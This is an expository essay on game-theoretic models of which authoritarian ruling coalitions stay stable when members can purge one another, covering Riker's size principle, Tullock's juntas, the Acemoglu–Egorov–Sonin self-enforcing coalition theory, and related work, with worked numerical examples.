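# Ruling coalitions whose members expect future purges: which ones hold together, and why

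## The problem: allies who can remove one another

A ruling coalition is a group of people or factions that holds power together, decides for everyone else and divides the gains. Examples include a military junta, the leadership of a single-party state, and a dictator together with the generals and ministers whose support keeps the dictator in office. Where no court or electorate has authority over such a group, its members are a danger to one another. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of the field, cites a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups ended the rule of 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of which groups survive when every member can foresee this danger.

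Three rulers are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose their strengths are 3, 4 and 5, so any two outweigh the third. They collect 120 million a year and share it in proportion to strength. If two of them remove the third, they share the full 120 million, still in proportion to strength.

| Who rules | Ruler A (strength 3) | Ruler B (strength 4) | Ruler C (strength 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 40 | 50 |
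| A and B | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| A and C | 45 | 0 | 75 |
| B and C | 0 | 53 | 67 |

Every pair would gain by removing the third member, and some of the gains are large. A and B, for example, would each take home about 70% more without C. Yet all three might still be in office next year. Friendship or habit could explain this, but the models are meant to explain it even among people who care only about their own share. That explanation depends on what the two survivors could do to each other afterwards.

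### Power, purges and promises

In these models, each member of the ruling coalition has a positive number for their power, which represents guns, votes, offices or other sources of strength. A group's power is the sum of its members' powers. This is a simplification, since two generals who distrust each other may be weaker together than their troop numbers suggest, but it lets us work out exactly who can defeat whom.

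In a purge, some members of the coalition remove others. In the basic model, the victims permanently lose both income and power. A part of the coalition that holds more than a required share of the coalition's total power is a winning subcoalition, and it can purge the rest. Under majority rule, the required share is one half.

The three rulers could agree never to purge one another, but they lack commitment, the ability to make a promise that one will be unable or unwilling to break later. Two companies can rely on a contract because a court will make the one that breaks it pay. A government in a democracy has some reason to respect the constitution because judges can overrule it and voters can dismiss it. The three rulers could appoint a judge to enforce their pact, but any two who decided to break it could also dismiss the judge. The public can't hold them to it either, because in a non-democracy,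 as Egorov and Sonin define it, people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting.

This weakness also hurts the dictator. A dictator would often like to reassure useful allies, since an ally who expects a purge has good reason to strike first. Magaloni, in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that dictators who cannot commit to leaving their "loyal friends" unharmed live in permanent danger of overthrow by members of the elite and outside rivals. She thinks that ruling parties and elections can ease the problem. One of the harder questions in this literature is whether such institutions bind a ruler or last only as long as the ruler finds them convenient.

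### Four tools from game theory

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to them and the payoff each player receives from each outcome. One small game can illustrate all four tools used in the later models.

A provincial commander may lend his troops to a ruler for a year in return for a promised share of the taxes the troops help collect. If he keeps them at home, he and the ruler each get 2. If he lends them and the ruler pays him his share, he gets 3 and she gets 5. If he lends them and she keeps everything, he gets 0 and she gets 8.

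**Backward induction** means solving a game from its last decision to its first. Here the ruler decides last. Once she has the troops and the taxes, she ends up with 5 if she pays and 8 if she refuses, so she refuses. The commander foresees this and keeps his troops at home. Both end up with 2, which is less than either would have had under the bargain. If the ruler could commit to paying, she would end up with 5 instead of 2.

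**Subgame-perfect equilibrium** is a more general form of the same idea. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing plans alone. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this condition also holds in every subgame, including those that are never reached. Suppose the commander threatens to burn the treasury if the ruler cheats him. Burning it would cost her 18 and him 1. If she believed him, she would pay. But once she has cheated, burning the treasury would only make him poorer, so he would not do it, and subgame perfection rules out the threat.

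The **discount factor**, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. At β = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A patient person has a high β. Suppose the ruler and the commander meet every year without end, and he lends his troops until she first cheats, and never again. By cheating, she gains an extra 3 this year but loses 3 in every later year, a loss worth 3β/(1 − β) today. She keeps her word if β is at least one half, so patience can partly replace a court in enforcing her promise.

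A **Markov strategy** is a plan that depends only on the current state, not on how the players reached it. A commander with such a plan cannot hold last year's fraud against the ruler, because this year's situation looks the same whether or not she cheated. The ruler therefore cheats whenever she can, however patient she is, so the commander never lends to her. But a purge changes the state by reducing three rulers to two, so players using Markov strategies can respond to it.

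Many models in this field restrict players to Markov strategies, which keeps the mathematics manageable and stops the modeller from explaining everything by grudges and reputations. But Egorov and Sonin point out that Markov games cannot represent path dependence, where past events shape later choices, and that this matters a good deal when rulers hold office for life and defeated rivals may return by force.

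### Riker: coalitions shrink until they can only just win

Two older predictions bear on the three rulers. The first comes from William Riker, a political scientist who did much to bring game theory into his discipline. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he argued that under certain conditions only minimum winning coalitions occur, meaning coalitions just large enough to win. He called this the size principle. According to Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, the conditions are that the players are rational, have perfect information, can make side payments to one another, and are in a zero-sum game, where whatever the winners gain the losers lose. Riker used "rational" mainly to mean that politicians want to win.

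The principle depends mainly on the zero-sum condition, under which a coalition of everybody is worth nothing because there is nobody left to take from. Later writers argued over an example with five players. If four of them combine against the fifth, they take 20 and get 5 each. If three combine against two, they take 30 and get 10 each, while each loser is down 15. Three members of the four-player coalition therefore have a reason to expel the fourth.

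The fourth member has a reason to resist, because expulsion would turn a gain of 5 into a loss of 15. In 1971 the political scientist Robert Butterworth suggested that such a member would buy safety by paying 6 to each of the others. They would then have 11 each, which is more than the 10 they would get from the expulsion, and the fourth would lose 13 instead of 15. Riker replied that this amounts to a three-player coalition worth 33, when the rules allow it only 30. A few years later Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith made the point more exact by requiring that every group inside a coalition receive at least as much as it could win by itself. The bribed coalition fails this test because the fourth member and any two of the others hold 11 + 11 − 13 = 9 between them, but could win 30 by expelling the remaining one. The bribe also has a commitment problem, since nothing prevents the three from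 taking the money and expelling the fourth member anyway.

Riker himself expected real coalitions to be larger than the minimum when information is poor. In his example, two loyal blocs of 48 compete for five independents in an assembly of 101, so each bloc needs three of them to reach the winning 51 votes. A leader who cannot tell which offers the independents have accepted has reason to approach four or five of them, and may end up with more support than necessary. This is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to test because, as Damiani observes, a defender can attribute any oversized coalition to imperfect information.

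Riker looked for evidence in history instead, mainly in cases where a party with few opponents began to shrink itself. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party nearly disappeared, and almost every American politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. In Riker's reading, Andrew Jackson led a coalition so broad that it was almost worthless when he became president in 1829, and he drove some members out by picking fights with them. This reading makes sense of quarrels that had looked petty, but a few selected cases cannot show how often oversized coalitions stay oversized.

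More fundamentally, the size principle does not settle the case of the three rulers because a permanent purge removes the victims from the count, so the survivors need only a majority of those left. Jackson's opponents lost influence but kept their votes, so the number needed for a majority stayed the same. If the winning 51 in Riker's assembly of 101 purge the other 50, 26 members become a majority. If those 26 purge the rest, 14 become a majority, and if each new majority takes the immediate gain, successive majorities shrink to 8, 5, 3 and 2. If members have equal power, the process stops at two because neither can outvote the other. If one of the last two is stronger, only that one remains.

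### Tullock: juntas shrink to one man

The economist Gordon Tullock reached much the same conclusion from his reading of history, writing that a dictator "lives continuously under the Sword of Damocles". He had noticed that the people who overthrow a government are mostly its own high officials. According to Econlib's short biography, *Gordon Tullock*, he explained this by arguing that people join a revolt only if they expect a large benefit for taking part, such as a post in the new regime.

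In *Autocracy* (1987), Tullock applied this view to the councils that often take power after a coup or the death of a dictator. A council's members share the benefits of office. A plotter can always offer to remove some senior colleagues, move everyone else up a rank, and divide the same benefits among fewer people. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so once a plot looks likely to succeed, the undecided hurry to join it. Either the plotters or their targets are then removed, and the council shrinks in both cases. Tullock thought that such councils almost always give way to a single autocrat. His examples included many South American juntas and the Soviet leadership after the death of Lenin, after the death of Stalin, and after the fall of Khrushchev.

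The Soviet examples also show a limit of the claim, because the regime returned to rule by council three times and one-man rule never outlasted the ruler. It is also unclear what one-man rule means, since even the most powerful dictator depends on other people to carry out orders. And some groups seem not to shrink at all. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that in many non-democracies several factions balance one another because none can defeat the rest, and that the usual picture of a winner-take-all fight is misleading.

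One weakness of the chain of purges from 101 down to two is that it assumes people look only one step ahead. Of the 26 members who purge their colleagues in the second round, 12 will be victims in the third. A member who reasons by backward induction would want to know whether he would be among them before he agreed to the second round, and might well refuse. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built their models around this kind of foresight. In these models, a coalition can stop shrinking while it is still larger than it needs to be, and well before it is down to one, which contradicts both of the older predictions.

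If that is right, the size of a group is a poor guide to its safety. One has to ask which groups last, which members they leave out (possibly the strongest), and what could upset a group that has been stable for years, such as a death, a new weapon or a change in the voting rule. The same questions arise for any small group that comes to control advanced AI, but the models apply there only as far as their assumptions about power, permanent removal and broken promises hold.

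## How unstable smaller groups hold a larger one together

Rulers A, B and C have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them would gain at first by removing the third. But if A helps B remove C, A is left alone with B, who is stronger and can take everything. If A foresees this, A refuses to help, and C stays in office.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a general theory on this reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). For a group of any size, it predicts the "ultimate ruling coalition", the members who will be left when no further purge will happen. They reach the same prediction in two ways, by solving a game of proposals and votes and by listing conditions that any sensible prediction should meet.

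### Powers and payoffs

Each person i has power γ(i), which everybody knows, and a coalition X has total power γ(X). A part Y of that coalition is winning if γ(Y) > αγ(X), where the threshold α is at least one half and less than one. Under majority rule, α is one half. Because α is never below one half, any two winning parts of the same coalition share at least one member, and much of the theory depends on this overlap.

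Once Y has purged the rest of X, only the survivors' power counts, so the next group of plotters needs power greater than αγ(Y) instead of αγ(X).

What people receive depends on who is left at the end. Write wᵢ(X) for the payoff to person i if X is the ultimate ruling coalition. The model makes three assumptions about it:

- Everyone would rather be inside the final coalition than outside it.
- Someone who would belong to either of two final coalitions prefers the one in which their own power is a larger share of the total.
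- Someone who would be outside both does not care which of them rules.

The simplest payoff of this kind is wᵢ(X) = γ(i)/γ(X) for members and zero for everyone else, which is how A, B and C divide their 120 million. The results depend only on how people rank the outcomes, so nobody has to measure how much better one is than another.

A member's own power is fixed, so their share is larger when the coalition's total power is smaller. Everyone who would belong to both of two possible coalitions therefore prefers the one with less total power.

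Finally, each purge lowers every survivor's payoff by a small amount ε (epsilon), which might represent the trouble of organising a new government. This amount is too small to outweigh any difference between the payoffs above, so it affects a choice only when someone would otherwise be indifferent.

In this version of the theory, members receive payoffs only at the end of the game. They gain nothing from being in power between purges, so impatience is not a factor.

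### The game, step by step

The game starts with everyone in the coalition and proceeds as follows.

1. Chance picks a member to make a proposal.
2. The proposer names the group that should stay. It must include the proposer, and it may be the whole coalition.
3. The people in the proposed group vote one at a time, in random order, and each sees the earlier votes. Everyone outside the proposed group counts as voting no.
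4. If the people voting yes hold more than a share α of the current coalition's power, the proposal passes. A proposal to keep everyone ends the game. Otherwise the people outside the proposed group leave for good, each survivor pays ε, and the survivors return to step 1.
5. If the proposal fails, chance picks a member who has not yet made a proposal in this round, and the game goes back to step 2. The game ends if everyone has had a turn and nothing has passed.

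The coalition in place when the game ends is the ultimate ruling coalition. Each purge makes the group smaller, and nobody proposes twice in the same round, so the game is finite and can be solved by backward induction.

Suppose A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5 and decide by majority rule. Their total power is 12, so a proposal needs the support of more than 6. If B proposes that only A and B stay, both must vote yes, because they have 7 together and neither has more than 6 alone. Once C is out, the total falls to 7 and a proposal needs more than 3.5. B has 4, so B can then pass a proposal to rule alone without A's vote. A foresees this and votes no in the first round.

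The other pairs fail for the same reason. A would not join C to purge B, because C would then hold 5 out of 8, a majority, and could purge A. B would not join C to purge A, because C would then hold 5 out of 9 and could purge B. Each purge needs the vote of the weaker partner, who would be purged next. No one can carry out a purge alone, since even C has only 5 out of 12. So all three stay and receive 30, 40 and 50 million.

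This differs from the balance among factions that Newson and Trebbi describe, because here any two of the three rulers can defeat the third. The third is safe because the winners could not trust each other afterwards.

### Four conditions on the answer

The game fixes many details, such as who may speak and in what order people vote. Real plotters follow no such rules, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. The 2008 paper therefore also approaches the problem without a game. Let φ(X) be the set of coalitions that could end up in power starting from X. Usually φ(X) contains just one coalition. The paper requires φ to satisfy four axioms.

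| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | There is always an answer, and it never brings in outsiders. | φ(X) ≠ ∅, and if Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ⊆ X |
| Power | The final coalition is strong enough to purge everyone else. | If Y ∈ φ(X), then γ(Y) > αγ(X) |
| Self-enforcement | The final coalition would stay as it is if it were the starting coalition. | If Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ∈ φ(Y) |
| Rationality | Of the coalitions that are strong enough and would last, the one with the least total power forms. | If Y ∈ φ(X), Z ⊆ X, γ(Z) > αγ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z), then Z ∉ φ(X) exactly when γ(Y) < γ(Z) |

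Self-enforcement is where foresight enters. It prevents the theory from predicting a coalition that would fall apart as soon as it took power.

The rationality axiom selects the lightest coalition, rather than the one its strongest member likes best, because winning coalitions overlap. Suppose two coalitions are both strong enough and both would last. The people who belong to both prefer the lighter one, and the heavier one can't form without their votes because everyone outside the lighter coalition holds less than half of the power.

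### A rule for finding the survivors

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both winning and self-enforcing. This definition uses the term it defines, but it is not circular because it applies the term only to smaller groups. One can therefore start with single individuals, who are self-enforcing because they have nobody left to purge, and work up through pairs, threes and so on.

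For a coalition X, list every smaller group inside it that is winning and that earlier steps have shown to be self-enforcing. Call this list M(X), and add X itself. The rule selects whichever entry has the least total power:

φ(X) = the Z in M(X) ∪ {X} with the smallest γ(Z)

X is heavier than any of its parts, so the rule selects X only if M(X) is empty. This means a coalition stays whole when no group inside it could throw out the rest and then hold together on its own.

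Under majority rule, a pair whose members have different powers breaks up, because the stronger member has more than half the power and a person ruling alone is self-enforcing. So no pair within a group of three is self-enforcing, and only a member who outweighs the other two combined can break up the group. If there is no such member, all three stay. A, B and C stay together because 5 is less than 3 + 4.

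Suppose four generals have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The total is 23, so a winning group needs more than 11.5. Eight groups have enough power, including all four generals together.

| Winning group | Total power | Would it hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 10} | 12 | No: 10 outweighs 2 |
| {2, 4, 7} | 13 | No: 7 outweighs 2 + 4 |
| {4, 10} | 14 | No: 10 outweighs 4 |
| {2, 4, 10} | 16 | No: 10 outweighs 2 + 4 |
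| {7, 10} | 17 | No: 10 outweighs 7 |
| {2, 7, 10} | 19 | No: 10 outweighs 2 + 7 |
| {4, 7, 10} | 21 | Yes: 10 is less than 4 + 7 |
| {2, 4, 7, 10} | 23 | No: {4, 7, 10} can purge 2 and then hold together |

Only {4, 7, 10} is both winning and self-enforcing, so the weakest general is removed and the other three rule. Riker's size principle would predict {2, 10}, which has just enough power to win. The strongest general would prefer that pair, since he would receive 10/12 of the income instead of 10/21. But he needs a partner to form it, and no partner would expect to survive. The coalition that does form has 21 of the original 23 units of power, far more than it needs, and three members, where Tullock would expect one.

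The strongest general in this example narrowly keeps his place. With slightly more power, he would outweigh the other two survivors combined and could rule alone after a purge of the fourth general, so they would have no reason to join him in that purge. This is one reason extra power does not always help the person who has it, and in some groups the strongest member is the one who has to be removed.

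### What the theorems prove

By the first theorem in the 2008 paper, exactly one φ satisfies the four axioms, and the rule above finds it. The proof is by induction on the size of the coalition. Suppose we know the answer for every coalition with fewer than n members, and let X have n. By inclusion and power, the answer for X must be X or a winning part of X. By self-enforcement, a part of X qualifies only if it would stay whole by itself, which we already know because it has fewer than n members. This leaves X and the groups in M(X), and rationality requires choosing the lightest of them. X itself is always a candidate, so the axioms determine exactly one answer at each step.

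There can still be ties. If three rulers each have a power of exactly 1, any pair has 2 out of 3 and neither partner can outvote the other, so all three pairs are winning and self-enforcing. The rule then predicts that some pair will take power, but not which one. Powers are generic if no two different coalitions have exactly the same total, and in that case φ(X) always contains a single coalition. Almost any set of numbers drawn at random is generic, but votes on a committee may not be, since each member may have exactly one.

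The second and third theorems connect the axioms to the game. By the second, every coalition in φ(X) is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the players reach it with at most one purge. By the third, if powers are generic, the same coalition survives in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, regardless of the order in which players speak and vote.

To see why, suppose the rule selects coalition K from X, but a member proposes another group, Y. Since Y is smaller than X, everyone can already work out which coalition, L, it would end in. The vote on Y is therefore a choice between L and K.

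Suppose L has enough power to win in X by itself. Then L is in M(X) and is heavier than K, the lightest coalition in M(X). Every member of K votes against Y, because L would either leave them out or give them a smaller share. They hold more than half of the power, so Y fails. If L does not have enough power to win in X, Y can pass only with votes from people who belong to Y but not to L. These people would be voting for a purge that leads to their own removal, and any of them with a place in K has a reason to refuse.

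Some of them may have no place in K either, as with the weakest of the four generals. He loses his office if {4, 7, 10} forms, and if he joins the strongest general in a pair, he loses it one round later. If ε were zero, he would be indifferent between the two. He might then agree to the pair if the strongest general spoke first, and the strongest would rule alone after two purges. With ε above zero, the weakest general would lose ε in the first purge and get nothing in return, so he votes no. The same loss also gives the members of K a reason to form it directly instead of through several smaller purges.

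So the prediction for the four generals is less secure than the table suggests. The weakest general has almost nothing at stake in his vote, so a small bribe or a grudge against the two colleagues who are about to remove him could change it and give the strongest general his partner. The prediction for A, B and C does not have this weakness, because the person with the deciding vote would give up a secure share of the income and end with nothing by changing it.

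Subgame-perfect equilibrium only rules out gains from one person changing plans alone, which seems a serious limitation here because plotters act together. With generic powers, however, the equilibria are also perfectly coalition-proof. This means that no group can gain at any stage by jointly changing its plans, provided the new plan is itself safe from betrayal by some of the group. For example, A and B could agree to remove C, and both would briefly be better off, but the agreement fails this test because B would then betray A.

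### What happens when the assumptions change

#### Uncertainty about strength

Everyone in the model knows everyone else's power. Other work on dictatorship explains much through secrets and mistaken beliefs, but Egorov and Sonin note that the driving force in many models of coalition formation is the same under perfect information. One advantage is that the 2008 model can explain why a ruler refuses a tempting purge without assuming deception. However, the explanation relies on people being sure who would win a later fight.

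Suppose that A and B know that one of them has a power of 3 and the other a power of 4, but neither knows who has which. Together they can still remove C. Each then has an even chance of being the stronger one and taking all 120 million, which is worth 60 million on average. If they leave C alone, each receives 30 or 40 million, an average of 35 million. If they care only about average income, both will vote to purge C, though they may still hold back if losing means death rather than poverty. This is a problem for the theory, because the coalition of three is stable only when the weaker partner in each pair knows that he is the weaker one. Two generals who each believe they are the stronger would also be willing to take the risk.

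#### Side payments

In the model, members cannot pay one another for their votes. One defence of this assumption is that a promise to pay after the purge would be worthless. B can offer A any sum for help against C and then refuse to pay, as the ruler did to the provincial commander.

This defence does not cover money paid in advance. Counting a single year's income, B could give A 35 million before the vote. Even after losing office, A would have more than the 30 million from staying in the coalition. B would then rule alone and keep 85 million, more than twice the usual share. C would then have good reason to offer A more, and it is no longer clear who would end up in power.

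For such a deal to work, A must be able to keep the money after losing all power, perhaps by sending it abroad. B also needs a way to stop A from taking the money and then voting no. Both are hard to arrange without courts. The ban on side payments is therefore more reasonable where a fallen ruler loses everything than where a fallen ruler can retire comfortably to another country.

#### Victims who come back

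Permanent purges protect the coalition of three, even though they make politics look more dangerous. Suppose instead that C loses office but keeps an army of 5 and can return if invited. A and B hold the other 7 of the 12 units of power. If B turns on A, A can call C back, and together they outweigh B by 8 to 4, so B has to leave A alone.

Neither partner has a reason to switch sides either. A earns 51 million with B and would earn 45 million with C. B earns 69 million with A and would earn 53 million with C. So A and B can rule together safely, which gives them a reason to remove C and makes the group of three unstable. Riker's principle also predicts this outcome, since the pair is the smallest winning coalition.

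Rulers can influence which of these situations they are in by choosing whether to exile or kill a rival. Egorov and Sonin point out that purging challengers raises the stakes if the regime later falls, so a ruler may prefer to leave defeated rivals alive even though they could come back. The basic model does not include this choice.

#### Who gets the victims' power

When C falls in the 2008 model, C's power disappears. In practice, somebody usually takes over the victim's soldiers or ministry. The model's results don't change if the survivors divide the victim's power in proportion to their own, because everyone's power then grows by the same percentage and the theory depends only on each member's share of the total.

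Other ways of dividing the troops do make a difference. Suppose that the strongest survivor among the four generals always takes over the victims' troops. If the others remove the weakest general, the powers become 4, 7 and 12, and the strongest general outweighs the other two combined and can remove them both. Those two can foresee this, so they have reason to defend the weakest general, whom they would otherwise have purged. Under this rule, no smaller group of the four would hold together, so all four stay in power.

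Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, studied a related case in which members grow stronger according to the share of the resource they win. He analyzed the case where victims die separately from the case where they survive. He found that self-enforcement can fail when winners accumulate power. He had to limit either the powers people may have or the coalitions they may form to keep both self-enforcement and rationality. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) also let winners gain power, and they allow losers to take part in later rounds. The 2008 theorem needs no such limits, but only because its members' powers never change.

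#### How members divide the income

The theory also relies on members agreeing about which of two coalitions is better. They agree because the theory assumes that a member's payoff rises with their share of power. They would also agree if payoffs were split equally, since everyone would want as few colleagues as possible. If payoffs combine the two rules, members can disagree.

Suppose members divide half of the income equally and half in proportion to power. Two allies, with powers of 2 and 10, can take in either two partners with a power of 1 each or one partner with a power of 8. The weaker ally gets about 20% of the income with the two small partners and 22% with the large one. The stronger ally gets 48% with the small partners and 42% with the large one. Because the allies disagree, the rationality axiom no longer determines which coalition they should form. Jandoc found that such disagreements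 can arise in general when the sharing rule changes, and he worked out the conditions under which they can't.

### The same principle outside the purge

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin later dropped several of these assumptions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). They replaced the shrinking coalition with a set of possible political arrangements, each of which determines who has the power to change it and what everyone receives while it lasts. A move from one arrangement to another may bring people into power as well as remove them, so the framework doesn't require a purge to be permanent.

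They do need a different restriction, which they call acyclicity. Roughly, a series of changes must not be able to lead back to its starting point if each change is supported by people strong enough to make it. Under this condition, they could work out which arrangements would last from any starting point. Their general result is that, as in the case of the three rulers, an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that sufficiently powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable.

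In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, which involves no purges, an elite rules as an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would then have enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it refuses the first reform to avoid the second, and absolute monarchy survives. Their general point is that people may resist a change that would make society more efficient because of the further changes that would follow.

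## Why the strongest contender can be left out

Suppose four generals rule together by majority, with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a purge needs the support of generals with a combined power of more than 11. The strongest general loses office, even though he is at least twice as powerful as any other and needs only one ally to win.

He will have trouble finding that ally, because he outweighs any single colleague who joins him and could rule alone afterwards. Two allies would be no safer, because even the generals with strengths 4 and 5 have only 9 between them, less than he has. The three weaker generals have 12 together, which is enough to remove him, and theirs is the only winning group that would hold together. Once he has gone, they are safe from one another, just like rulers A, B and C, who have the same strengths.

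This prediction is firmer than the one for the generals with 2, 4, 7 and 10, where the weakest would lose his office whatever he did. Here each of the three weaker generals has a secure share of the income (25%, 33% and 42%) and would lose all of it by helping the strongest.

### Proposition 6

Acemoglu and colleagues state a general version of this result as Proposition 6 of their 2008 paper. Number the members from weakest to strongest, so that γ₁ is the smallest power and γₙ the largest. Under majority rule, suppose that

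γ₂ + … + γₙ₋₁ < γₙ < γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ₋₁

If the strongest member has less power than all the others combined, but more than all the others except the weakest combined, then either everyone stays in the coalition or the strongest is left out.

The strongest member cannot rule alone because of the upper bound, so he needs partners. The lower bound prevents him from finding them for a smaller group. Any such group leaves out at least one colleague, so his partners have at most γ₂ + … + γₙ₋₁ between them. He would outweigh them and could purge them all, so they refuse to join.

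The other members remove the strongest contender if they would hold together after he was gone; otherwise everyone stays. Removing him takes all of them, because if even the weakest stayed out, the rest would have less power than he does.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example of the second outcome, a junta of four generals with powers of 3, 7, 11 and 20. The strongest general's power lies between the bounds of 18 and 21, and the other three could defeat him together. But the general with 11 would then outweigh the remaining two, who have 10 between them. The two weakest generals therefore keep the strongest in office because he protects them from the second strongest.

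The gap between the two bounds equals the power of the weakest member, so in a large group with one very weak member the proposition covers only a narrow range. The strongest member can also lose his place outside that range.

### How gaining power can hurt

If five rulers have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, the total is 68, so a winning group needs more than 34. Of the groups that can win and then hold together, {2, 20, 21} has the least total power, at 43. It needs the weakest ruler because 2 + 20 is just enough to stop the strongest from taking over. The strongest receives 21/43 of the income, or about 49%.

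If his power rises from 21 to 40 and the others' power stays the same, a winning group needs more than 43.5, so he still can't rule alone. But he now outweighs any two of his colleagues combined, so no group of three that includes him would last. He would also dominate his partners in every group of four except {10, 15, 20, 40}, where the other three have 45 and could remove him. The final group is {10, 15, 20}, and he gets nothing.

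The change also affects who else stays in office. The rulers with 10 and 15 would have lost office when he had 21, but his new strength lets them keep it. The ruler with 2 loses his place, although his own power has not changed.

With power above 47, the strongest member would outweigh his four colleagues combined and could remove them. But as he rose from 21, he would pass through levels of power at which they would want to remove him and still could. A sudden or secret build-up would therefore be safer than a gradual one.

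### Disarming to keep a place

If extra power can get a ruler removed from office, he may want to give some up. Acemoglu and colleagues point out in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), which builds on the 2008 model, that a member may gain by disarming.

Suppose the strongest of the generals with power 3, 4, 5 and 10 can reduce his power before anyone votes. If he cuts it to 6, he is no longer stronger than the generals with 3 and 4 combined, so he could rule with them safely. They still prefer the general with 5, because a weaker partner leaves them a larger share of the income. If he cuts it to 4.5, he becomes the weaker partner, and the final group is {3, 4, 4.5}. He receives 39% of the income, and the general with 5 loses office.

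That general now has a reason to cut his own power below 4.5, and the others may have to respond. The basic model does not show where this contest would end, since it takes everyone's power as given.

For the cut to work, the others must see it and believe it will last. Suppose the strongest general could rebuild his forces once the general with 5 had gone. He would have 10 again, against colleagues with 3 and 4, and could remove them both. They would foresee this and treat him as if he had never disarmed. Promising not to rearm wouldn't help, because a ruler who could commit to that could probably also commit to not purging them.

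The strongest contender therefore has to destroy something that would take him a long time to replace. Scrapping heavy weapons may be convincing, but disbanding a regiment is less convincing if the soldiers would return when he called or another general could hire them. A reputation or a network of friends in the army is harder still to give up. Fan (2019) extended the 2008 model by letting members destroy their own power. According to Polborn and Polborn, this allows them to make credible alliances. It is much less clear how often real rulers can do this, especially if they also need their weapons against foreign enemies.

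### Too domineering or too expensive

The idea that strength can be a disadvantage is older than these models. The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a version of it in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956). He assumed that people want control over as many others as possible, that the stronger side controls the weaker, and that allies add their strengths together.

Suppose rulers A, B and C have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Before anyone forms an alliance, C controls both others, B controls A, and A controls nobody. A gains control over one person by joining either B or C, since the pair would control the third ruler. B gains by joining A but not by joining C, because B already controls A. Caplow therefore expected A to join either B or C, which means the weakest ruler is always in the winning pair and the strongest may be left out.

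Another sociologist, William Gamson, proposed a theory in 1961 that applies to groups of any size, and argued that it was consistent with Caplow's. *Gamson's law and hedonic games* (Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber, 2007) later analysed his game, in which members of the winning coalition share its payoff in proportion to the resources they bring. People therefore look for the winning coalition with the fewest total resources. A and B would each earn more with each other than with C, so they form a coalition and leave C out.

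Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, restated both theories mathematically. One of his tests is whether an alliance belongs to the core, the set of outcomes that no group has both the power and the desire to change. Only the alliance of A and B passes this test on Gamson's assumptions, while the alliance of A and C also passes on Caplow's, because A has no reason to prefer one partner over the other.

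For Caplow, a strong partner is unattractive because he is hard to control, and for Gamson, because he takes a large share. Nobody in either theory fears the next purge, but in the 2008 model a strong partner may also take everything later. The three accounts sometimes lead to the same answer, so we cannot tell which of them is right just from the removal of a strong ruler.

| Powers | Gamson's prediction | Prediction of the 2008 model |
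|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | {3, 4} | {3, 4, 5} |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 21 | {15, 20} | {2, 20, 21} |
| 2, 10, 15, 20, 40 | {10, 15, 20} | {10, 15, 20} |

The predictions differ when the winning coalition with the least combined power would break up afterwards. In the third row, for example, the ruler with 15 has reason to join the ruler with 20 only if he expects their alliance to last. Early experiments on Caplow's theory treated alliances as permanent, so this question did not arise.

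The explanations also differ in whether the strongest ruler could save himself by offering to take a smaller share. This could work if his colleagues object to the share he demands, but not if they fear him, because he could break his promise as soon as their rivals had gone. The Soviet leaders who removed Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, in 1953 may have had this fear. In three-way duels, the weakest shooter can have an advantage for yet another reason, which is that the others aim at each other first.

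### Why people may join the strongest anyway

In practice, people often side with the strongest contender. The models can also produce this result, but only if one or more of their assumptions change.

Dropping the assumption that members can't pay for votes gives the strongest general the best bargaining position in the group, provided recipients can keep the side payments after a purge. Suppose the generals with 3, 4, 5 and 10 are dividing 120 million. The three weaker generals must all vote together to remove the strongest, but he needs only one of their votes to win. The general with 3 expects 30 million from the alliance of three, so the strongest could offer him 35 million in advance. The other two could raise their colleague's share, but the strongest could then approach one of them instead. He can offer nearly 120 million for a single vote, and the alliance can't give each of its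 three members that much.

Power also matters outside the coalition when its members need protection from an enemy. Suppose a foreign enemy will overrun any government with less than 15 units of power. The three weaker generals would fall because they have only 12. The generals with 5 and 10 have exactly 15, so they can survive together. The stronger one could remove the weaker, but he would then face the enemy with only 10 and lose. The enemy therefore makes the stronger general useful as an ally and gives him a reason to spare his partner, who would be in danger again if the enemy disappeared.

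If the strongest member could make binding promises, contrary to the assumption about commitment, the outcome would change for the generals with 2, 4, 7 and 10. The weakest expects to lose office, so he would join the strongest in return for a believable promise of safety and a sixth of the income. With 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest would have to promise both safety and a smaller share for himself, because the general with 3 would receive 3/13 of the income alongside him but can have 3/12 with the other two. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson argues that a leader can recruit more support by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down.

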